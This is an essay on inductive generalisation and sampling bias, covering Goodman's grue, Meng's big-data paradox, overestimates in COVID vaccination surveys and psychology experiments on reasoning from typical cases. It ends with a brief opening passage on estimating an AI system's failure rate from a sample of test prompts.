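Every emerald in the sample is both green and grue, so if we expect the population to match the sample, we should expect the remaining emeralds to be both green and blue. Counting possible samples cannot settle which colour to expect, because most large samples match their population in the proportion of grue things as well as green things. Examining more emeralds before 2030 doesn't help either. Each is certain to be green under both hypotheses, so it leaves the odds between them unchanged, as another white swan from Europe would. An observer could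 travel to Australia to look for other swans, but nobody can examine a 2031 emerald today. Peirce's rule of naming the property beforehand doesn't exclude grue, since Goodman defined it in advance.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a companion word, *bleen*, for things that are blue and examined before 2030, or green and not examined before then. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date.

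Goodman called a property *projectible* if finding it in examined cases supports expecting it in unexamined ones. To explain why green is projectible and grue is not, he argued that "green" is better *entrenched*, because people have used it in countless past predictions and "grue" in almost none. When two predictions conflict, he recommended the one that uses the better entrenched word. This describes what people do but doesn't explain why a habit of speech should be a guide to the colour of emeralds. In a community that had always used "grue", the same rule would favour the prediction that unexamined emeralds are blue.

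The American philosopher W. V. Quine appealed to natural kinds instead of language. He held that green things form a natural kind and grue things do not, so only "green" is projectible. Slater and Borghini point out that Quine then has to explain what makes a kind natural, which is also a hard question. If the answer is that its properties are projectible, the explanation is circular. Quine had a better answer for chemistry, where substances are alike if their molecules contain the same elements arranged in the same way, but that standard does not extend to every subject. Norton adds that even a complete list of natural kinds would not show how strong a particular induction is. Many useful properties also do not pick out natural kinds. For example, a random sample can show what share of a group was born in France, although people born in France are not a natural kind.

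### Grue as a sampling problem

In *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, Thorn and Schurz (2024) ask which properties can be generalised reliably under ideal conditions. Their first condition is random sampling. The second, *domain stability*, is roughly that choosing a different sample would not have changed what the objects are like. A green emerald in the sample would still have been green if it had been left out, but it would not have been grue, because a green stone is grue only if someone examines it in time.

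They tested the difference by simulation, using a population of 10,000 objects and random samples of 100. Their version of grue referred to the sample instead of a date. An object had the altered property if it was green and in the sample, or not green and outside it. For green, the average gap between sample and population was at most 4 percentage points, whatever the true proportion. For the altered property, the gap could be much larger. If all 10,000 objects are green, the whole sample has the altered property but only 1 per cent of the population does, so the estimate is wrong by 99 points.

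Godfrey-Smith had already proposed treating much of the grue problem as an ordinary problem of confounding and bias in data analysis. The idea fits Peirce's view that an induction depends on how the investigator obtained the cases. It also lets us generalise with predicates such as "born in France", which Quine's answer would seem to exclude.

The approach still relies on facts about colour to decide between green and grue, much as Norton would expect. Thorn and Schurz acknowledge that they could have programmed the simulation to fix which objects have the altered property before drawing the sample. That property would then have generalised well, and green would not have. They reject this arrangement for real emeralds because common sense and science agree that greenness depends on a thing's surface and not on who has looked at it. They do not try to convince someone who doubts all of science.

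Random sampling is harder to achieve. Thorn and Schurz think investigators often come close enough to the ideal conditions, but in the version of Goodman's example that uses a date, investigators cannot sample the emeralds of 2031, any more than they can sample Broad's unhatched ravens. Investigators need some other reason to believe that the later emeralds are like the earlier ones, such as knowledge of how the mineral forms.

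Some artificial properties cause trouble even under ideal conditions. Suppose every emerald has a slightly different mass, and an investigator lists the masses of the emeralds in the sample. Every sampled emerald then has the property "has one of the listed masses, or is blue", and generalising it would imply that all the others are blue. The property does not mention the sample or a date, and whether an emerald has it does not depend on who examines it. To exclude such cases, Thorn and Schurz add a rule that an investigator should not generalise a property if the evidence for it depends on another property that is known to be much more common in the sample than elsewhere. In this example, the other property is having one of the listed masses. They describe their full set of rules as provisional.

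The rules can also forbid inferences that look sensible. In an example that Thorn and Schurz take from the philosopher Eric Johannesson, a device accepts any whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 and returns 0 or 1. An investigator tries 1,000 inputs at random and finds that the device returns 1 for every even number tried and 0 for every odd one. Another pattern fits the same 1,000 results but predicts the opposite output for every untested input. By Thorn and Schurz's standards, the investigator may generalise neither pattern without prior expectations about what such devices do. Peirce's requirement seems to give a better result here. If the investigator wrote down the even-and-odd pattern before the random draw, 1,000 successes would be good evidence that it holds for nearly all inputs. Nobody could have written down the rival pattern in advance except by guessing which inputs would be drawn.

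Although Thorn and Schurz do not require properties to be natural, they found that natural categories have a small advantage when there are few cases. They simulated populations of a million objects clustered around eight prototypes, like the clusters on Broad's map. One set of categories grouped similar objects together, and the other divided the range of a single quality into eight equal parts. In small samples, the share of objects in each category was closer to the share in the whole population when the categories followed the clusters, but this advantage disappeared as the samples grew.

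## How selection makes a large sample misleading

In a random draw, a case's chance of entering the sample does not depend on whether it has the property being studied. When the two are related, the sample has a *selection effect*. Collecting more cases in the same way does not remove the distortion, and it can make people more confident in a wrong answer.

Suppose half the voters in a country support a candidate. A pollster contacts voters at random, and 9.5 per cent of the candidate's supporters answer, compared with 10.5 per cent of everyone else. Supporters then make up 9.5 out of every 20 answers, or 47.5 per cent, which is 2.5 percentage points too low. If the pollster contacts ten times as many voters, supporters will still make up about 47.5 per cent of those who answer.

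A poll's total error has two parts. Random error comes from chance in who is sampled, and its typical size, $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, shrinks as the number of answers $n$ grows. The other part, the *bias*, is 2.5 points at every sample size. Pollsters usually report a margin of error of two standard deviations, which accounts only for the random error.

| Answers | Reported margin of error | Chance that the reported range includes the true share |
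|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | 93% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 84% |
| 1,000 | ±3.2 points | 66% |
| 2,500 | ±2 points | 31% |
| 10,000 | ±1 point | 0.1% |

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, called this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In a 2021 blog discussion, *Unrepresentative big surveys*, Andrew Gelman objected that a bigger sample is no more biased than a smaller one collected in the same way. The political scientist Shiro Kuriwaki agreed, but replied that bias makes up more of the total error as random error shrinks.

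### Meng's identity

Meng found an exact formula for the error. Number the members of the population from 1 to $N$. Let $X$ be 1 for a member who has the property and 0 for one who does not, and let $R$ be 1 for a member in the sample and 0 for one outside it. Write $E$ for an average over the whole population, so that $E(R)$ is $f$, the fraction sampled. The true share is $E(X)$. The share in the sample is $E(RX)/E(R)$, because $RX$ is 1 only for sampled members who have the property. The error is therefore

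$$\frac{E(RX)}{E(R)}-E(X)=\frac{E(RX)-E(R)\,E(X)}{E(R)}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,X)}{f}.$$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Since $R$ is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Writing $\rho$ for the correlation between being sampled and having the property, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the property, gives

$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma.$$

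This is only algebra, so it holds for every sample, random or not, provided that the recorded answers are true.

Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. By a rough guess, all the polls from the last weeks of the campaign contained answers from up to 1 per cent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely than other voters to report their choice, and Meng estimated the correlation at −0.005. With $f=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the error is

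$$-0.005\times\sqrt{99}\times0.5\approx-0.025,$$

or 2.5 points too low for Trump.

To find the effective sample size, we ask how large a simple random sample would have the same typical error. Unlike the design effect for ravens from the same site, this calculation counts bias as well as random error. A random sample of size $m$ has an average squared error of about $\sigma^2/m$. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's formula gives

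$$m=\frac{f}{(1-f)\,\rho^2}=\frac{0.01}{0.99\times0.000025}\approx404.$$

So 2.3 million answers give an estimate about as accurate as 400 random ones would. An analyst who treated the 2.3 million as a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.07 percentage points, although a random sample of 404 has a margin of about 5 points.

The correlation of −0.005 came from one large online survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study. Meng compared the answers of 35,829 confirmed voters with the election result in each state. For Hillary Clinton's supporters the correlations centred on zero, but for Trump's they were almost all negative. The sample was only about 0.03 per cent of the people who voted, so Meng had to assume that the correlation would be the same in a sample of 1 per cent. However, the correlation can change with sample size. In the example of the pollster, the error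 is 2.5 points whether the pollster contacts a tenth of all voters or all of them, but the correlation is −0.005 in the first case and −0.017 in the second. Meng's calculation illustrates how large an error a tiny correlation can cause, but it does not measure how wrong the 2016 polls were.

The formula also explains why the size of the population hardly mattered for samples from a barrel. In a simple random sample, chance produces a correlation whose square averages $1/(N-1)$, so the correlation gets smaller as the population grows. Its typical size is 0.00007 for 230 million eligible voters, and a correlation of −0.005 is about 76 times as large. If people's own behaviour keeps the correlation fixed, it doesn't shrink as the population grows, and the error is $\rho\sqrt{N-1}$ times the typical error of a random sample of the same size. This ratio is higher in a large country than in a small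 one.

According to the Harvard Gazette's *2 early vaccination surveys worse than worthless thanks to 'big data paradox'* (2021), a census official once asked Meng and other statisticians to choose between a representative sample of 5 per cent of the population and tax records that covered 80 per cent but might be unrepresentative. They chose the 5 per cent sample, even when the official raised the records' coverage to 90 per cent. If the correlation between being in the records and the quantity being measured were only 0.05, the records would be as informative as a random sample of just 1,600 people at 80 per cent coverage, or 3,600 at 90 per cent. By comparison, a random sample of 5 per cent of American voters would contain more than 11 million people.

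Real surveys rarely get answers from everyone they select, which makes the choice harder. Meng compared the records covering 80 per cent of the population with a survey that selects 1 per cent at random and gets answers from 60 per cent of those selected. The records are more accurate unless their correlation is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. A big data set can therefore be the better choice when its selection is not much worse than the survey's.

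### Three surveys of vaccination

Investigators can calculate the correlation only when they later learn the true share, which they rarely do. They could for COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared the CDC's count with three online surveys that had asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

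| Survey | Responses | Error in mid-May 2021 | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points | about 9 |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points | about 13 |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points | about 140 |

The last column divides 0.25, the largest possible variance of a yes-or-no property, by the square of the error. The results match published findings that Delphi–Facebook had an effective sample size below 10 in April and that Household Pulse had lost over 99 per cent of its size by May. The figure for Axios–Ipsos is very rough, because chance strongly affects a single small survey. If the CDC's count was wrong by 5 per cent, the Axios–Ipsos error could have been from 1 to 7 points, and the equivalent random sample from about 50 to 2,500. Over the whole period, the 95 per cent ranges for Axios–Ipsos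 included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

The two large surveys began with random selection but lost most of its benefit. Delphi–Facebook invited a random sample of active Facebook users, and on a typical day about 1 per cent of those who saw the invitation took part. Household Pulse could invite only the roughly 80 per cent of households for which the Census Bureau had an email address or mobile number, and about 7 per cent responded. Axios–Ipsos used a panel that the polling company Ipsos had recruited by post from a list of addresses. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panellists who had none, and about half of those invited to each wave answered.

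Delphi–Facebook's designers meant it mainly for comparisons between places and over time. A constant bias would cancel out of those comparisons, but the bias wasn't constant. Both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination rose in the spring, then showed it levelling off in late July while the CDC's count kept rising.

Small samples can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online polls, and two missed the CDC figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination figures for adults under 60. The median error was 9.8 points, and 24 of the surveys were too high by more than chance would explain. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India, the Facebook survey, with about 25,000 responses a week, had an average error of 37 points, while a designed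 survey of about 2,700 had an average error of 14 points.

### Ways a sample becomes unfair

A *convenience sample* consists of cases that were easy to reach. It misleads when ease of reach is related to the property being studied. In one Axios–Ipsos wave, the 21 panellists who had needed a tablet to get online were 24 percentage points less likely to have had a vaccine dose than the rest, so a survey of only people who already had internet access would have overestimated vaccination.

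With *non-response*, the investigator reaches the right people but some of them don't answer. A survey about how busy people are will miss many who are too busy to fill it in. Convenience and non-response often occur together, but they need different remedies. Better lists help reach people who were left out, while reminders, payment or a shorter questionnaire may persuade non-respondents to answer.

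Selection by *survival* leaves out cases that disappeared before the study began. Suppose someone studies firms that have traded for twenty years and finds that many borrowed heavily when they were young. Heavy borrowing may still be dangerous, because the firms it ruined are not in the sample. Examining every surviving firm would not fix this, but old company registers might, because they can include firms that failed.

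Someone can also choose favourable cases deliberately. A tutor who advertises the marks of the ten best pupils may report every mark truthfully, but a reader also needs to know how many pupils the tutor taught. Ten marks drawn at random from the full list would be more informative.

Finally, an investigator can choose every case fairly but *stop when the result pleases*. Suppose two drinks are equally popular. The maker of one asks people which they prefer, one at a time, and stops as soon as its own drink is ahead, or after 99 people if that never happens. It can report a majority for its drink in about 92 per cent of such surveys, many of which end with the first person. This is the one kind of unfairness that a larger sample greatly reduces. If the maker had to ask at least 10,000 people before stopping, the reported share would be very close to one half, although the maker could still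 often report a tiny lead. Peirce's rule of fixing the number of cases in advance removes the problem completely.

### Repairs and their assumptions

Before collecting any data, investigators can *stratify*, which means dividing the population into groups and sampling each group separately. If half the population lives in towns and half in the countryside, a pollster might draw 500 people from each so that both have the right share of the sample. But the pollster has to know how large the groups are, and the sample can still be misleading if the people who answer within each group differ from those who don't.

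*Reweighting* makes a similar correction afterwards by counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily. Suppose half the population lives in towns, where 60 per cent have had a vaccine dose, and half in the countryside, where 40 per cent have. The true share is 50 per cent. If 80 per cent of the answers come from towns, the raw result is 56 per cent. Giving each group half the total weight brings the result back to 50 per cent.

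The correction works because place was the only thing connecting vaccination with answering. Now suppose that in both places vaccinated people are also twice as likely to answer as their unvaccinated neighbours. The vaccinated share of those who answer rises to 75 per cent in towns and 57 per cent in the countryside. With 80 per cent of answers still coming from towns, the raw result is 71 per cent, and reweighting by place lowers it only to 66. That is 16 points too high, because weighting by place cannot correct for a difference in response between people who live in the same place.

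Something similar probably happened to Household Pulse. People with no education beyond high school made up 39 per cent of American adults but only 14 per cent of its respondents in one March wave. The survey corrected that share exactly by weighting, and also weighted for race, age and sex, but it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political allegiance and living in a rural area contributed to the error. Neither large survey asked about party, and neither weighted for rural areas within states. Asking about party would not have been enough, because weighting also requires each group's true share of the population, and no undisputed figure exists for the party allegiance of all American adults.

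Weighting cannot represent a group that was never sampled, because there are no answers from that group to multiply. If a survey reaches only 80 per cent of the population and finds the property in 60 per cent of those people, the share in the whole population could be anywhere from 48 to 68 per cent, even if the survey measured the reachable part perfectly. An investigator can narrow the range by assuming that the missing people resemble some group in the sample, but the survey provides no evidence for that assumption.

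Weighting also increases random error, especially when a few respondents have very large weights. If an investigator wrongly estimates that someone had a tiny chance of answering, that person's answer can dominate the result. Axios–Ipsos needed little weighting because its sample was already close to the population. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its March waves using only age and gender, as Delphi–Facebook mostly did, the resulting estimate of vaccination was 2 percentage points too high. Delphi–Facebook's estimate was 11 points too high at about the same time, so most of the difference between the two surveys came from whom they recruited.

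A *small random check sample* can correct for features that nobody recorded. The investigator draws a few hundred people at random, follows up until nearly all have answered, and compares the result with the big sample. For a property that half the population has, 400 complete answers have a margin of error of about 5 points, enough to reveal a bias of 17 points but not one of 2. The check requires answers from almost everyone selected, because a check sample in which only 7 per cent reply may have the same bias as the big one. When an investigator combines the two samples, Meng's formula implies that the small one should get far more weight than its size suggests.

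The remaining option is to *model the selection*, by making an explicit assumption about how far answering depends on the property itself. Andridge (2023), in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias*, tried this on the two large vaccination surveys. The method first uses age, sex, education, race and ethnicity to give each respondent a score for how likely they are to have had a dose. The respondents had higher average scores than the adult population, which suggested that the surveys overestimated vaccination. To turn the gap in scores into a correction, the model multiplies it by

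$$\frac{\phi+(1-\phi)r}{\phi r+(1-\phi)},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the score and a person's underlying tendency to be vaccinated. The number $\phi$ is 0 if answering depends only on the score, as ordinary reweighting assumes, and 1 if it depends only on that tendency. The survey contains no information about $\phi$, so Andridge let it take every value from 0 to 1. When $r$ is 0.5, the multiplier runs from 0.5 to 2. When $r$ is 0.25, as in the early weeks, it runs from 0.25 to 4.

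The model corrected the estimates in the right direction every time, and its ranges always included the CDC figure, but they were wide. For reluctance to be vaccinated, which has no official count, the ranges averaged about 40 points for Household Pulse and 30 for Delphi–Facebook. The multiplier is positive for every value of $\phi$, so the model assumes that hidden selection pushes the result in the same direction as the visible differences in age, education and so on. If the respondents' scores had matched the population's, the model would have made no correction, however strongly unvaccinated people avoided the survey.

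Investigators can also use the correlation from an earlier survey whose error they know. The Harvard Gazette reports that Kuriwaki and Michael Isakov used the errors of the 2016 polls to correctly predict that pollsters would be overconfident in 2020. This works only if people's reasons for answering or refusing stay much the same from one survey to the next.

### Looking for bias from inside the sample

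Nobody can calculate $\rho$ from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample has $R=1$ and a correlation requires $R$ to vary. If an investigator could, Meng's formula would give the exact error, and the investigator could work out the true share from any sample of known size. This is the algebra behind Stuart's paradox that examining a sample cannot show whether it is free from selection bias.

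An investigator can still find warning signs. Household Pulse had too few less educated respondents, which showed, without any information about doses, that its selection was unfair in one respect. But a sample whose recorded features match the population may still be biased on the property under study, as Household Pulse was after weighting.

Comparing two samples can also reveal bias. In late March 2021, Delphi–Facebook's state estimates of the share of people willing to be vaccinated were on average 8.5 percentage points below Household Pulse's, although the questions were almost identical. Random error could not explain such a large gap between surveys of that size, so at least one was biased. Agreement between samples is weaker evidence that they are unbiased, even if they follow Peirce's advice and are drawn by different methods. Both of these surveys, for example, overestimated how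 many people had already had a dose.

An outside count can reveal the error directly if the investigator hasn't already used it to adjust the sample. Since June 2021, the American survey panel AP–NORC has weighted its COVID-19 results to match the CDC's vaccination figure. Its vaccination estimate therefore matches the CDC's figure by design, so comparing the two no longer tests how fairly the panel selects people. Even an independent match can be a coincidence. In late November 2021, the estimates from Delphi–Facebook and Household Pulse agreed with the CDC's count, but only because the count had risen to the level where the surveys had been stuck since July.

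## How people judge from typical and atypical cases

Outside science, people often generalise from one or two cases, such as a neighbour's illness or a newspaper story, and seldom draw random samples or check their conclusions against an official count. Someone may tell them whether the case is typical. Psychologists have studied this in experiments since the 1970s. Participants often allowed sensibly for how much a group varies and how the sample was chosen, but warning them that a vivid case was unusual had little effect.

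### Typical cases and representative samples

A *typical case* is close to what is usual in its category. Suppose a tailor wants to know what proportion of people a standard coat fits, and tries it on 100 people of roughly average height. Heights follow a bell curve, and the coat fits anyone within one standard deviation of the average. It fits all 100 people but only 68 per cent of the population. Everyone in the sample is typical, but the sample is unrepresentative because it contains no tall or short people. The tailor could still estimate the average height fairly accurately, so someone can judge an average well from typical cases and still misjudge a proportion.

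Looking only for variety would not help the tailor either. A sample of the 50 tallest and 50 shortest people in town would include nobody the coat fits, while a random sample of 100 would include about 68.

If only one case can be examined, a typical one is usually the better guide, and people seem to agree. In 1990, the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues found that typical examples make a generalisation more convincing. People are readier to believe that all birds have some unfamiliar property if they learn that robins have it than if they learn that penguins do. Osherson's group also found that diverse examples are more convincing than similar ones. In an example from *Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019), a property that dogs and whales share seems more likely to belong to all mammals than one that dogs and cats share.

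People's preference for typical examples can conflict with their preference for diverse ones. A whale is a very untypical mammal, but finding a property in whales shows that it is not restricted to land animals. Later experiments by Hayes and others suggest that people prefer diverse examples only when they believe someone chose the examples to be helpful. A helpful person who mentions only dogs and cats may be hinting that the property is limited to pets or carnivores, but there is no such hint when the examples turned up by chance.

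Thinking about a typical case can make people forget the rest of the category. *Prototype Effect and the Persuasiveness of Generalizations* discusses the claim that children are unreliable witnesses, which is better supported for a six-year-old than for an eight-year-old. People who picture a seven-year-old when they hear the word "child" may apply the same doubts to much older children.

The case that comes to mind may not even be typical. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a model in which people judging a group recall the types that most distinguish it from other groups. When two groups are similar, those types can be rare and extreme. If 2 per cent of one town's residents are millionaires and 0.5 per cent of the next town's are, the first town may become known for its millionaires even though 98 per cent of its residents are not millionaires.

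### Warnings that a case is atypical

In 1980, Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett tested whether people would discount a case if they knew it was unusual. Participants read an unflattering account of one welfare recipient. Half also received statistics showing that this person had been on welfare for a typical length of time, and the other half received statistics showing that the stay was much longer than normal. Participants then gave their views of welfare recipients in general. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a textbook summary, the story made attitudes less positive in both groups.

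In a second study, participants watched an interview with a prison guard who seemed either humane or callous, and then judged prison guards in general. They generalised from this guard, and a warning that the guard was atypical again made little difference.

Participants' generalisations from the welfare case are partly defensible. The statistics concerned how long the recipient had been on welfare, and a participant could have thought that someone with an unusually long stay might still behave much like other recipients. This defence is weaker for the guard, because a warning that a guard is unlike other guards would naturally cover how the guard treats prisoners. An extreme guard does show how harsh guards can be, but is a worse guide to ordinary guards than a typical one.

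Hamill's group was also generalising from a few examples, since a different welfare story might have had a different effect. The remedy is to use several examples of a category in an experiment instead of one, which psychologists call *stimulus sampling*. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, tested whether 106 undergraduates, 72 graduate students and 48 psychology faculty members could see the need for it. The participants mostly could not unless the problem was rather obvious, so professional training does not reliably prevent the mistake.

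### How many specimens people want

People are better at judging how far to generalise from a few ordinary specimens. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) asked 46 students to imagine exploring a remote island and encountering birds called shreebles, a people called the Barratos and a rare element called floridium. Each student read about one, three or twenty specimens that all had the same property, then estimated what percentage of the whole group had it and gave a reason.

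For floridium's properties and the Barratos' skin colour, the most common estimate was 100 per cent even after a single specimen. Students were more cautious about the shreebles' colour and nesting habits, and about whether the Barratos were obese. Even after twenty specimens, their average estimates for these properties were lower than those for floridium and skin colour after one. The table combines all three sample sizes and leaves out students who gave other kinds of reason.

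| Property | Students who said the group was uniform | Their average estimate | Students who said the group varied | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 98% | 8 | 82% |
| Floridium burns green | 31 | 97% | 6 | 82% |
| Barratos are brown | 31 | 98% | 8 | 80% |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus trees | 8 | 96% | 19 | 78% |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 | 95% | 22 | 75% |
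| Barratos are obese | 5 | 79% | 31 | 53% |

A larger sample clearly raised the students' estimates only for obesity, the property that most of them expected to vary. There was a weaker sign of the same effect for the colour of shreebles. The students therefore generalised from one piece of floridium much as chemists do from one piece of bismuth, but were more cautious about obesity. Someone who wrongly believes that a group is uniform will generalise too confidently from one member.

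These beliefs can also change without any new evidence. In 1980, George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a video of one student making a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music, and asked how 100 others had chosen. Viewers generalised more from the one student when they thought the group came from the other university. Quattrone and Jones attributed this to people's familiarity with how varied their own group is.

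Nisbett and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 students at the University of Michigan, using Ohio State as the other university. The difference was about as large as in the original experiment, but with fewer participants, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven. They also asked some students to first list the most common subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university they were judging. These students generalised more from the person in the video, mainly when judging Michigan. Thinking about what was usual at their own university apparently made them forget how much its students differed.

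People also distinguish between many observations and many individuals. In an experiment about an imaginary city, *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* found that participants judged a behaviour to be more widespread when more different people had performed it, and that how often it occurred mattered less. This is sensible, because ten good deeds by one resident are weak evidence about the other residents.

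### Samples selected by a known rule

Hayes and colleagues tested whether people take account of how someone selected a sample. In their first experiment, 100 undergraduates saw 20 small birds from an island, all with "plaxium blood", and estimated how many of ten sparrows, pigeons, owls, ostriches, mice and lizards would have it. Half the students learned that the researchers had only had time to examine small birds, which Hayes's group calls *category sampling*. The rest learned that the researchers had screened animals for plaxium blood and kept only those that had it, which is *property sampling*.

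The same 20 birds should lead to different conclusions under the two rules. Suppose that half the island's animals are small birds, and that either only small birds have plaxium blood or all the animals do. Under category sampling, every bird in the sample would have plaxium blood in either case, so the sample does not help to decide between the two hypotheses. Under property sampling, an animal that passes the screening is certain to be a small bird if only small birds have plaxium blood, but has only an even chance of being one if all animals do. Each small bird therefore doubles the odds that the property is restricted to small birds. More generally, if small birds are a share $b$ of the animals, then $n$ of them in a row multiply those odds by

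$$\left(\frac{1}{b}\right)^n \text{ under property sampling, and by } 1 \text{ under category sampling.}$$

If $b$ is one half, a sample of 20 birds multiplies the odds by about a million. The absence of mice and lizards from the sample is strong evidence that they lack plaxium blood, but only if the screening could have included them.

Students did generalise less under property sampling. The results were about 14 times more probable if there was a real difference than if there was none (a *Bayes factor* of about 14). This replicated a finding Lawson and Kalish reported in 2009 in *Sample selection and inductive generalization*. Some students also saw five other animals without plaxium blood. This greatly reduced generalisation under category sampling but had no clear effect under property sampling, where the missing animals had already suggested the same conclusion.

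In the second experiment, 225 people recruited online learned about rocks on an imaginary planet. They saw only small rocks, all containing plaxium. The explanation given was either that the robot collecting them had a claw too small for larger rocks or that it used a camera that detected plaxium. After two rocks, the explanation made no clear difference to people's predictions about other rocks. After six it did, with a Bayes factor of about 2,700, and after twelve the evidence was stronger. If half the planet's rocks are small, the formula multiplies the odds of a restriction by only 4 after two small rocks in a row, but by 4,096 after twelve.

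The third experiment did not fully confirm the researchers' predictions. They told 789 people either that large rocks were about six times as common as small ones or the reverse, and then showed them nine small rocks. If a plaxium-detecting camera selected the rocks, this sample raises the odds that only small rocks contain plaxium by a factor of about 40 million when large rocks are common, but only about 4 when they are rare. The selection rule should therefore have mattered much less when large rocks were rare. Participants were more inclined to expect plaxium in large rocks when those rocks were rare, but there was no clear sign that their rarity reduced the effect of the selection rule. Three similar experiments had much the same result.

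In the fourth experiment, with 423 people, Hayes and colleagues made the difference about 25 to 1 and showed the numbers of large and small rocks in side-by-side columns. This time, as predicted, the selection rule affected predictions about the three largest sizes when large rocks were common, but had no clear effect when they were rare.

Property sampling also screens out every small bird without plaxium blood, so the sample cannot show what proportion of small birds have it. Hayes's group built a mathematical model that allowed for these missing birds. Its predictions closely matched people's answers overall, but under property sampling its estimates for small birds were lower than theirs, especially in the first experiment. People seem to have thought less about the missing small birds than about the missing mice and lizards.

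Telling people that a sample is random can even make them trust it less. In another study by Nisbett and colleagues, 157 students read about David, a school-leaver choosing between two universities, and advised him which to attend. His friends, who were already studying at them, preferred one, but David preferred the other after spending a day at each. When the students were not told how he had planned his visits, 74 per cent recommended the university he had enjoyed, but only 56 per cent did when they were told that he had listed the possible classes and activities and chosen among them by dropping a pencil on the list.

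David's visits were better evidence when he chose them at random, although they were still a small sample. Mentioning the pencil apparently reminded students that what someone sees in a single day on campus depends on luck, which was just as true in the version without the pencil. When other students compared the two versions directly, most who had a preference rated the random visits as better evidence.

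### Why people succeed at one task and fail at another

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained many errors by the *representativeness heuristic*, the habit of judging probability by resemblance. Despite the name, it has little to do with representative samples. They told people that about 45 babies are born each day in one hospital and about 15 in another, and asked which has more days when at least 60 per cent of the babies are boys. Most said the two would be equal, presumably because 60 per cent resembles the expected 50 per cent equally well in both. But if boys and girls are equally likely, such days make up about 30 per cent of days at the smaller hospital and 12 per cent at the larger. Similarly, a welfare recipient who fits people's picture of welfare recipients will still fit it after they read that the case is unusual.

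Nisbett and colleagues argued that people also have rough statistical rules, which they use when it is clear what the cases are and how they were sampled, when the role of chance is obvious, or when their culture encourages statistical thinking. In one set of problems, 41 per cent of answers about things like sports results and test scores used statistical reasoning, compared with 12 per cent of answers about personal preferences and other subjective judgements. Experience may also help. When asked why the stars of a football try-out usually disappoint later, 56 per cent of people who had played team sports chose the explanation that those players had done better than usual at the try-out, compared with 35 per cent of people who had not. People with and without acting experience differed by a similar amount on a question about auditions.

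Training had larger effects. Nisbett's group asked people why a diner who had an excellent first meal at a restaurant was disappointed on the second visit. Students without statistical training almost never suggested that the first meal had been a lucky sample, unless the diner had picked it by dropping a pencil on the menu. More than 80 per cent of the answers from scientists with doctorates suggested this, with or without the pencil. The scientists may simply have been better at mathematics, but in a separate survey, students at the end of a statistics course gave more statistical answers to questions about baseball than other students did at the beginning.

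Critics have argued that a quick shortcut can be reasonable if it usually works, and that psychologists sometimes apply the wrong standard or set misleading problems. Ayton and Pascoe (1995), in *Bias in human judgement under uncertainty?*, review the argument that the evidence for bias may depend on such flaws. Nisbett and colleagues replied to the critics that people use statistical principles on some problems but not others, which suggests that they find the principles hard to apply rather than deliberately setting them aside. They conceded that some people with statistical training might not think a statistical answer was right for every problem. A student choosing a course, for example, might reasonably give extra weight to having enjoyed its first class, because other students' ratings measure other people's tastes.

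Hayes's third and fourth experiments suggest a further explanation, that people are more likely to use a statistic when they can see it clearly. Hamill's participants had a detailed story about one person but only a brief statistic. Similarly, participants in Hayes's third experiment had a detailed account of the selection rule but only a brief one of how common each size of rock was. But the studies differ in other ways. Many more people have opinions about welfare than about plaxium. Participants in the rock experiments also had to pass a short test on the instructions, including the selection rule, before they saw any rocks.

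In ordinary life, people often do not know that a selection rule exists. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a manager who studies current employees to find out which qualities lead to success in a job. The manager may never think about the applicants the firm rejected, some of whom may have had the same qualities or might have done well without them.

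## What a clean test record shows about an AI system's failure rate

Developers often test an AI system on a few hundred or a few thousand cases, then release it to people who may use it millions of times a day. For a language model, which responds to questions and requests in text, each case is a *prompt*, the text someone gives the system. The test prompts are the sample, and the population is every prompt the system will receive in *deployment*, meaning real use. The *failure rate* is the share of uses in which the system does some unwanted thing, such as explaining how to make a nerve gas. It has to be reported with the scoring method, because a stricter judge will count more answers as failures.

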